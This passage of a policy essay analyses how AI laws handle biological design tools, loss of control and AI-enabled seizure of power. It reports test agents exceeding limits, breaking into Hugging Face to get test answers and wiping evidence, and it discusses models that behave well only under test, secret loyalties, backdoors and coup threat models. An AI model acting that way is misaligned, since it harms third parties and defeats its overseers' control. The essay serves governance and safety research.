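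A statute would also have to specify who the participants are. The laboratory trial tested only whether AI enables novices to do bench work they couldn't otherwise do. It didn't test whether AI helps a trained team design something new, which would be harder to test because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define. Nor did it cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Passing a novice trial would show little about whether a model could help a rogue scientist. The regulator, not the developer, should therefore choose the participants and the task, and change them as models improve.

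### Biological design tools

Some of the most specialised models fall outside these laws, including biological design tools, which are trained on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences rather than ordinary text. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026) describes one called Evo 2, trained on roughly 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. Researchers at the Arc Institute used it to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the genomes worked.

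People disagree about how new those viruses were. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares the result to a close paraphrase of a poem, produced by a language model that had studied many copies of that poem. On this view, the tool is far from being able to invent a dangerous virus. It still matters for the law, because a somewhat better tool would face the same rules, and there are currently almost none.

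Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters, and its training took about 2 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND formula. That is a fiftieth of the American threshold and a fifth of the European one. SB 53 would not cover it even if it had used more compute, because the law applies only to models "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The June 2026 draft has the same test. The European Commission may consider biological sequences when it designates a model below its threshold, but it can designate only general-purpose models. Biden's order did cover such tools, with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, about a twentieth of what Evo 2 used.

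Restoring that threshold would bring in many academic laboratories, most of them working on medicines, so the law should impose only a light duty on developers, such as notifying a regulator and explaining what data they left out. Evo 2's developers trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and a law could require others to do the same or justify not doing so.

Biological design tools mostly need a skilled user, which limits the danger from amateurs. General-purpose models may remove that limit by operating the tools themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents already beat the median expert at some DNA design tasks. If a frontier chatbot ran a design tool for an amateur, SB 53 would cover the chatbot's contribution as long as it was material. The company that built the design tool would have no duties under that law.

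## Rules on loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Unlike a rule on biological weapons, a rule on loss of control cannot build on a treaty, criminal statutes or trials with human volunteers. The worst form, a dangerous system that nobody can ever stop, has not happened, so drafters have no past case to describe. Milder incidents happened in the summer of 2026, and people still disagree about whether to call them loss of control.

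Older law does cover dangerous things that escape. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless himself. In *Read v. Lyons* (1947), the same court defined escape as movement from a place the defendant occupies or controls to a place outside it. An inspector injured by an exploding shell inside a munitions factory therefore lost her case.

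Neither case depended on whether the water or the shell had a goal, or on whether the escape was permanent. But the rule only compensates people for damage, so the neighbour could not have won anything for a near miss. An AI system can also get out of control without going anywhere, for example by continuing to run after an order to stop.

### What the current wordings require

Two of the routes to catastrophic harm in California's SB 53 concern control of the model: a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and an attack or crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The text of the law that AGORA reproduces doesn't define "evading" or "control".

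"Evading" suggests a purpose, since a lorry with failed brakes doesn't evade its driver. A court would have to decide whether a model can have a purpose, or else read the word to mean only that the controls failed. The word "user" is also a problem because, read literally, it covers a chatbot that evades the user's control by following its developer's policy and refusing a request. California's casualty threshold excludes such cases.

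The U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft of 2 June 2026 has no threshold of that kind for incident reports. Developers would have to report loss of control and any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures" within 15 days. The draft doesn't define loss of control, so a coding assistant that deletes the wrong folder might qualify. Since a late report could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, developers would probably report everything, and officials would have to pick out the few reports that deserved attention.

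Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to a news report on the website of Lieu's office, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. A developer's intent is easier to prove than a model's, because the developer's emails and test plans show what it meant to happen. The definition would not cover a developer that deliberately launched a dangerous agent and then could not stop it.

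The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to assess the risk of loss of control in advance. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code also sets deadlines for reporting actual incidents, which vary by type and include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

| Wording | Does the model need to intend it? | Does it need to last? | Does it need to cause damage? |
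|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (enacted): risk of a model "evading" control | Unclear | No | No, but severe harm must be foreseeable |
| SB 53: reportable loss of control | No | No | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| SB 53: reportable deception of the developer | Probably | No | No, but it must show a material increase in catastrophic risk |
| Discussion draft of 2 June 2026: reportable loss of control | No | Unclear | No |
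| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced bill): "loss-of-control scenario" | No, but the developer must not have intended it | No | No, but the action must be risky |
| EU code of practice (voluntary): risk to assess | No | Probably, since people must lose an ability | No |

California's damage requirement was a late change. A State Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists amendments to SB 53, including one that narrowed some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm".

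### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a set of cybersecurity problems. According to KQED, the models had instructions to hack but not to leave the test environment or enter another company's servers. They did both, breaking into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

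Jonathan Snow, an official in California's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. No one had died or suffered a bodily injury. The state might have relied on the deception clause, because the agents were cheating on a test set by their own developer. But that clause requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, and it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring that behaviour out. OpenAI would have said that the exclusion applied because it designed the evaluation to bring out hacking, though the state could have answered that nobody designed it to bring out an escape.

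The June draft would have required a report because the measures meant to contain the agents failed. The EU code would probably have required one within five days, if the AI Act applied to the test. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had incidents of its own, both told the European Commission before they told the public, according to a report carried by Euronext.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the summer's incidents, including similar ones at Anthropic and Meta, triggered SB 53. Although the law is partly about loss of control, it therefore did not require a report on the best-known example so far.

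### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it runs cyber tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute then found that agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission.

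The institute counted 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two test problems, according to its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Agents running on Mythos created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence, Fortune (2026) reports. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

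SB 53 would again require no report on the loss of control, because nobody was hurt. Its deception clause also fits badly, because it applies when a model deceives its developer, and these agents deceived outsiders and perhaps the institute, which was the model's user. The June draft is harder to apply here than to the Hugging Face break-in. The institute had deliberately switched off some safeguards, so those had not failed, and the draft doesn't specify whose control has to be lost. Anthropic could argue that it wasn't running the model. The EU code's deadline for a serious breach might not apply to a failed attack.

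The word "evading" may not cover Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic writes that all four occurred in cybersecurity evaluations built by one partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Someone interviewed by Fortune objected to calling such systems rogue, because the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". On that view, the model did not evade anything, although Anthropic had clearly lost control of its test.

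A critic quoted by Common Dreams makes a similar objection about OpenAI's agents and blames faulty reward functions, meaning that training rewarded the wrong behaviour. The objection is weaker there because the agents left an environment that OpenAI meant to keep them in. They would have been out of control even if a faulty reward function caused them to leave.

A reporting duty shouldn't depend on who wins this argument, because the owner of a hacked server needs the same information either way. A drafter could avoid the argument by listing events that show up in computer logs. A developer or tester would have to report any case in which a model entered a computer system without the owner's permission, kept running after an order to stop, or disabled the software monitoring it. This list would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests, and also the UK test if serious attempts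 counted. It would not cover the deleted folder. The duty would apply without a finding about intent, and even if no one was injured.

### Models that only the developer uses

An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). A law whose duties begin when a company releases a model would not cover a case like this. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists autonomous AI research among the most consequential uses of a company's internal models. A company may also have good commercial reasons to keep its strongest model for that work.

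SB 53 partly covers internal use. A developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to outsiders, and giving it to an outside tester doesn't count. But a large developer's safety framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. California should therefore learn something about OpenAI's research models, but the public can't request the summaries under the state's open-records law.

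Models still in training are harder to cover. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but the model counts as a frontier model only if it "was trained using" more than that. If a model escaped partway through training, after 6 × 10^25 operations, the developer could argue that it was not yet a frontier model, so the incident was not reportable even if the model injured someone. A legislature could fix this by including the compute the developer intends to use in the definition of a frontier model.

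### The EU's research exemption

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before it is on the market or in service. The Act does cover "testing in real-world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and neither company planned to test its agents on strangers' servers. A separate exemption covers models that exist solely for scientific research.

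Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies over the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the interviews with Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, and an anonymous Commission official. Scannell said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never anticipated agents escaping from a test. The official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but said it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

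The comparison gives a good reason for someone to have this power, but it doesn't show that the Act grants it. The exemption ends when a company places the model on the market or puts it into service, and an escape is neither in any ordinary sense. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

The Commission has a stronger argument in its 2025 guidelines. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If OpenAI used the research model to build or run ChatGPT, the model might be on the market even though no customer could use it directly. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission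 also considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run. The provider's duties apply throughout that lifecycle, so a company that eventually sells a model might have to answer for how it handled the model in testing.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four possible readings of the Act that would cover internal models, and the objections to each. Andrš likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. These arguments are plausible for a model that a company already relies on in its business, but much weaker for one that has only been tested. The Commission's guidelines also can't override an exemption in the Act itself.

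The AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models on the Commission's behalf, has had the power to investigate and fine companies since 2 August 2026. In October it decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and it sent both companies formal requests for information. It asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

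On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Stanciuc adds that a fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

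If a court adopted Scannell's reading, the Act would regulate a weaker model on sale to the public but not a stronger one that had never left testing. The EU could correct this by ending the exemption for models that exceed its compute threshold and can act on other computers.

### Outcomes and conditions

A rule about outcomes penalises a company after its model escapes or does damage. According to Bot Mutiny, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The plaintiff has a problem because the law's main offences require someone to act knowingly, and apparently no person at OpenAI chose to enter Hugging Face's systems. A legislature could remove this problem by making developers liable for escapes regardless of fault, as in *Rylands*. OpenAI could easily afford to compensate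 the victims of a break-in, but no court could enforce a judgment after a permanent loss of control that killed millions of people.

A rule about conditions requires precautions whether or not anything goes wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of certain powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Amendments to SB 53 described in a California State Assembly analysis would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but the enacted law has no such duty. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled.

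A shutdown rule also needs a time limit. Suppose 700 agents each take one action every ten seconds. If an engineer needs five minutes to find the right command, they take 21,000 actions in that time. If they stopped within 30 seconds of the order, they would take 2,100. For comparison, the whole attack on Hugging Face involved "tens of thousands" of automated actions, according to Fortune (2026). Someone also has to know that a shutdown order is needed. For days, OpenAI didn't know that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own, so a duty to monitor test systems would have helped more in that case than a shutdown switch.

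Another possible condition is that a named person must approve each large training run and each change that a model proposes to its own successor. This human oversight of AI research would address the closed loop that Arvind Narayanan wants regulators to watch for. The SAFE AI draft, another legislative proposal, includes a power to limit the pace of development, which would be much more drastic.

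A duty to report incidents is also a condition if it applies even when there is no damage. American aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board when flight controls fail, even if the plane lands safely. UVA Darden quotes a warning that badly designed regulation could discourage voluntary reporting and leave both government and industry less informed. In aviation, pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a NASA database within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could offer similar protection to developers that report quickly, while still fining those that hide an incident.

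### Compliance on paper

The usual objection to conditions is that a company can meet them on paper. It can install a shutdown switch that nobody has tested, or appoint a reviewer who approves every training run in a few seconds. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had a blowout preventer, a device for sealing the well in an emergency, but it failed when the well blew out in 2010, and 11 people died. Investigators found faulty wiring and a drained battery in the device's emergency controls.

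But inspectors could have found the wiring and the battery before the accident. Similarly, a regulator can arrive unannounced, order a developer to stop a running job, and time how long it takes. It can check how many proposals the reviewer has rejected, or submit a bad one to test whether the reviewer catches it. A rule that depends on the damage done gives an inspector nothing comparable to check in advance. Under a rule that sets conditions, the regulator also doesn't have to prove that a particular model is likely to escape.

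Inspections have limits because a drill tests the switch on a model that isn't resisting. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model that recognises a test could likewise comply only during the test, so inspectors should rely mainly on controls that work without the model's cooperation, such as cutting power to the chips or disconnecting them from the network.

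Regulators also need enough staff for inspections. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to its AI Office to monitor AI companies when its enforcement powers began. A team of that size could run shutdown drills at the few companies with frontier models, but it would struggle to read the logs of every internal test.

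## Rules on seizure of power

A seizure of power is an illegitimate takeover of a state or society. It doesn't require anyone to lose control of an AI system, because a plotter could use a model that follows instructions exactly and would pass every shutdown drill.

The right rule depends on who is taking power. If an AI system seizes power for itself, the rules on loss of control are the natural starting point. If a company or private group uses AI to take over a state, the law has to cover what people inside the developer are doing. If officials use AI to get around the legal limits on their power, the people who would normally enforce the law are also the suspects.

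### The disempowerment clause in the Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is aimed mainly at AI systems that act for themselves. In their summary of 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it has "sufficient capabilities" to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. The press release from Sanders's office uses a different test, the capacity to "overthrow human governments". Stan and Cappelletti both describe the text of 23 September as covering the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and neither mentions overthrowing a government.

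These tests set very different thresholds. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard took over the Comoros with about 50 men, so a system could meet the press release's test while being far from able to disempower humanity. "Undermining" is looser still, since software that helps people evade tax undermines the government a little, although a court would probably read the word more narrowly because of the words around it.

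A court would also have to decide what resources a tester should assume the model has, because the summary doesn't specify them. A model on a sealed server can't overthrow anyone, but the same model might if it controlled an army's drones or had a few hundred people willing to follow its instructions.

Nobody can run the full test, so the evidence would have to come from tests of separate steps. A laboratory could measure how often a model breaks into secure networks, raises money, persuades officials or keeps copies of itself running after a shutdown order. Suppose a takeover needs five steps, and the model succeeds at four of them 80% of the time and at the other only 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is:

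0.8^4 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02

A 2% chance of overthrowing the government is alarming, but "sufficient capabilities" suggests a system that would probably succeed. The estimate also depends heavily on the weakest step. If the model's success rate there were 50%, the overall chance would be about 20%. That step might well be one that nobody can test, such as whether soldiers would obey orders from a machine.

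The historical record is of little use for the estimate. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempted coups, about half of them successful, but people carried out every one, often in countries with weak institutions.

A prosecutor would therefore have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system could do something no system has ever done. The jury would have to make something close to the imaginary risk assessment that the Supreme Court rejected in *Johnson*. The clause would work better as an instruction to the bill's new department, which could set a limit for each test and require more safeguards as a model approached that limit.

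The ban may also not cover the federal government. According to the summary, it applies to any "person or entity", and in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019) the Supreme Court presumed that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government. The word "entity" might include it, but if the sponsors want to stop the Pentagon from building superintelligence, they should name federal agencies in the text.

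### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is mostly about people who use AI to take power. It starts from the fact that anyone trying to take over a country needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to help.

In South Korea, for example, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it partly credited the vote to the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their orders.

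If AI systems could do the jobs of the people a leader relies on to seize power, the leader would need much less cooperation. The leader would only have to replace enough of those people to overpower the ones who refused.

Replacing an army with obedient machines would attract attention, so Davidson and his co-authors also consider secret loyalties. The head of an AI company, or an engineer with enough access, could train a model to serve them while behaving normally in tests. Once AI does most of the work of building new models, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. An army might then buy autonomous weapons without knowing that they were loyal to someone else.

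Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can have a hidden instruction that survives ordinary checks, although inserting a flaw on cue is much simpler than staging a coup.

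The last part of the argument is that a company's best internal model may be well ahead of anything available to outsiders, and a few people may decide what it works on. They could use it to develop weapons, hack into government networks or plan a political campaign before anyone else knew the model existed.

In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson distinguishes three ways of using AI to seize power. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, or a private group could build its own force of AI-controlled weapons. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances, which might never look like a coup.

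### Rules against AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers write rules forbidding their models to help with coups, and keep those rules in contracts with governments. Models that do AI research should refuse to insert secret loyalties. Outside auditors should look for such loyalties in the models, the training data and the code. Developers should also disclose what their models can do and how they are using their compute, and share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups.

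The main proposals for governments are to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Governments should also build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

An inspector could check most of these conditions before anything went wrong, for example by reading access logs to see whether a chief executive had a private copy of the strongest model. Secret loyalties are harder to find, and an auditor's chances depend on what the developer hands over. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. A law that requires these audits should guarantee auditors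 access to model weights and training data.

The argument's main weakness is its timing. Replacing an army takes reliable robots as well as capable software, and the robots may come much later. That leaves more time to write rules for armed machines than for hacking or political manipulation, where software may be enough.

A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. A misaligned system could then take power for itself, so even someone who fears only AI takeover has good reason to worry about human plots. The commenter also notes that if the AI did hand power back to the plotter, this would at least suggest that alignment was working.

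Some of the proposals also conflict with other safety rules. Sharing a powerful model more widely makes it harder for a few people to monopolise it, but easier for someone to use it to make a pathogen. Giving access to a court, a legislative watchdog and a rival company would be safer than releasing the weights. An emergency power to shut models down, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, also needs care, because an official could use it to switch off everyone's AI except the government's.

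### What the law already forbids

Overthrowing the US government is already a crime. Anyone who incites, assists or engages in an insurrection can go to prison for up to 10 years under 18 U.S.C. 2383, and can't hold federal office afterwards. Seditious conspiracy, under 18 U.S.C. 2384, carries up to 20 years. It requires "two or more persons" who conspire to overthrow the government or oppose its authority by force.

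That wording assumes human accomplices. In *Sears v. United States* (1965), a federal appeals court held that someone can't conspire with a government informer who secretly means to frustrate the plan, because a conspiracy requires at least two people who intend to carry it out. An executive whose only accomplices were 10,000 AI agents would have a similar defence, since the agents aren't legal persons. The wording might also not cover a plot that relied on blackmail or false vote counts instead of force, though other criminal laws would apply.

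Laws against private armies can have the same problem. The Illinois statute that the Supreme Court upheld in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886) forbade "any body of men whatever" to form a military company without permission, and that phrase doesn't describe a fleet of armed drones.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorises it. The Insurrection Act authorises it in broad terms and gives the president much of the discretion over when they apply. The Posse Comitatus Act also concerns troops more than equipment. In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), a case about the occupation of Wounded Knee, a federal court held that supplying military equipment to civilian police did not violate the Act. The Act might therefore not apply if a civilian agency borrowed the army's AI systems and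 ran them itself.

Courts usually apply these laws after the event. A jury convicted Stewart Rhodes, the founder of the Oath Keepers militia, of seditious conspiracy nearly two years after the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. In September 2025, almost three months after troops arrived in Los Angeles, a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the Posse Comitatus Act there. An appeals court put the judge's order on hold within days.

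These rules also depend on officials to enforce them. President Trump commuted Rhodes's 18-year sentence in January 2025. After a successful coup, the new rulers would control the prosecutors and the pardon power.

A president is especially difficult to prosecute. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity for exercising their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Their subordinates don't have that immunity, so a soldier or official who receives an illegal order has a personal reason to refuse it. If an AI system took the soldier's or official's place, a later government might have nobody to prosecute.

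### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law and refuse illegal orders from the people they work for, as soldiers and officials are supposed to. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that officials should verify that agents will obey the law before entrusting them with government power.

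The proposal defines an AI agent as a system that matches a human expert at any task a person could do "in front of a computer", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. The definition is only illustrative, and a statute wouldn't need it. The statute could cover any AI system that does the work of a soldier, police officer or civil servant, however capable the system is.

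Under the proposal, agents would have legal duties without the rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spain's *entidades sin personalidad jurídica* (entities without legal personality). She is more doubtful about the engineering and warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent appears lawful during testing but breaks the law once oversight weakens. A secret loyalty would be a deliberate version of this, so the rule would need the same audits.

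It is also hard to decide which laws an agent should follow. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, refers to "some defined set" of human rules, which the agent would interpret with ordinary legal techniques as if they applied to a human. In the comments, O'Keefe says he doesn't want AI to follow every law. A critic replies that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway, so developers might do better to encode what people want. That wouldn't help against a coup, because an AI that serves its user's preferences would help a user who was plotting one. A short list of laws on violence, elections and the use of troops would cover most of the danger.

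Someone still has to interpret those laws. If an agent accepts the opinion of the government's own lawyers, a president can get around the rule by having them write a memo that calls an order legal. If the agent relies on its own reading, software can veto an elected government. Military law offers a compromise, since soldiers must refuse orders that any ordinary person would know were illegal but must generally obey the rest. An agent could follow the same rule, and pause and refer doubtful orders to a judge. But waiting for a judge would be too slow in a real emergency, and a plotter could divide an illegal plan into small orders that each looked lawful.

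A leader can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without its approval, while Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers stood in the building. An AI agent that checked only whether parliament had voted would have obeyed every decree that followed. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as "only a first step" that leaves many important questions unanswered.

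Even so, it is worth requiring government AI agents to follow the law. They would refuse an openly illegal order, such as one to shoot protesters or seize ballots, and a plotter who had to disguise every order would need more time and more help. The requirement is much less useful against an elected leader who takes power gradually and has the votes to rewrite the law.

### The exclusion for lawful federal activity

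The U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft of 2 June 2026 leaves risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 has nearly the same exclusion, and the House sponsors may have copied it.

The definition doesn't explain the exclusion, but California's obvious reason for it was that states can't regulate how the federal government does its work. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Maryland couldn't punish a postal driver for not having a state licence. This limit doesn't apply to Congress, so a federal statute wouldn't need the exclusion for that reason.

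Protecting military work is a better reason for the federal exclusion. The draft's harm clause covers large unsupervised cyberattacks. Without the exclusion, a company that built a model for authorised military hacking would have to treat the success of that work as a catastrophic risk. It might also have to describe the work to private auditors.

As written, the exclusion doesn't protect a coup, because a coup isn't lawful. But a developer has to assess the risk in advance, and the exclusion makes it easy to assume that a government customer will obey the law. The government's lawyers can also interpret the law to permit what the government wants to do. In August 2002 the Justice Department advised that harsh interrogation methods, including waterboarding, were legal, and it didn't withdraw its main opinion on torture until 2004.

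Deleting the exclusion would not close the gap. Suppose an official uses thousands of AI agents to reject valid ballots and stay in office. The draft would still not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because nobody dies and the property damage would be far below $1 billion. The official also directs the agents personally, so they aren't acting without human oversight or evading their user's control.

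### Seizure of power in the enacted laws

California's SB 53 doesn't name seizure of power as a harm. An AI system that overthrew a government for itself could count as a model evading control if the coup killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. A coup by people using an obedient model would count only if it also involved one of the listed weapons or a serious crime that the model committed without meaningful oversight. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 appear to have the same gap.

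The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing seizure of power. Recital 110, part of its introductory text, lists negative effects on "democratic processes" among the possible systemic risks. The EU code of practice also requires signatories to assess large-scale manipulation, which could help someone take power. But the Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it excludes many of the systems that officials would need for a coup.

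A legislature could add the use of a model to take or keep public power in violation of the constitution to the law's list of covered harms, with no minimum number of deaths. A developer would then have to explain in its safety framework who can use its strongest model and how it checks the model for secret loyalties. Those reports should go to the legislature as well as to an executive agency, because the agency might be working for the person taking power.

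## Requiring developers to show that a model is safe

A developer that publishes a safety framework describes its precautions but doesn't have to convince anyone that they are enough. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the three enacted state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Under California's law, a developer could accurately report a serious risk and release the model the next day if its own framework allowed it.

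Several federal proposals would instead require a safety demonstration, meaning evidence that a model is safe enough, before the developer may train, use or release it. The idea predates these proposals. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023, before American policy turned towards published frameworks.

### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

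The burden of proof determines which side has to produce the evidence and loses if it is inconclusive, while the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence has to be. In most regulation, the state carries the burden. For example, in 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos, a known cause of cancer, after ten years of work on the rule. The law required the agency to justify the ban with substantial evidence and to show that no less burdensome rule would be adequate. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Since Congress changed the law in 2016, a company can't start making a new chemical until the agency has reviewed it and made a finding about its risk.

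Who bears the burden of proof can depend on a detail such as a deadline. Under a 1938 law, American drug companies had to submit evidence of safety, but they could start selling after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hadn't objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

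The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the older default in a proposed federal framework for AI. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it couldn't block one, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore let developers release models that no one had determined were safe.

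The burden of proof also affects whether developers improve their tests. A developer that has to prove its model is safe has a reason to pay for research into better tests, and it has the model, logs and staff to do that research. If officials have to prove danger instead, the developer gains nothing from a better test and might lose a product because of it.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made oil companies write them for offshore platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl, Gaurav Sett and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope specifies the version of the model and how people will use it, so a case for a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers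 doesn't cover a downloadable copy.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues, sorts the arguments a developer could make into four types. The first is that the model can't cause a catastrophe even if someone tries to make it do so. If it could, the developer might rely on controls around the model, such as filters, monitoring and limited access. If the model could get past those controls, the developer would have to show that it can be trusted to behave well anyway. The fourth type relies on the judgement of other AI systems, once those have earned trust. Capability tests can help show that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, but nobody yet has a convincing way to show that a highly capable model is trustworthy.

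The table outlines a case for an invented chatbot that its developer hosts.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next year, the model will add fewer than 0.05 expected biological attacks |
| Argument | Few people will try, the model improves their chances only slightly, and safeguards stop nearly all of them from getting its help |
| Evidence | Intelligence estimates of how many people will try; an uplift trial with the safeguards off; attacks on the safeguards by hired testers |
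| Doubts | The trial's volunteers may not resemble real attackers; someone may publish a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets past the safeguards |

Suppose that 200 people try in a year, that the model's help would raise each person's chance of success by half a percentage point, and that 2% of them get past the safeguards:

200 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.02 extra attacks a year

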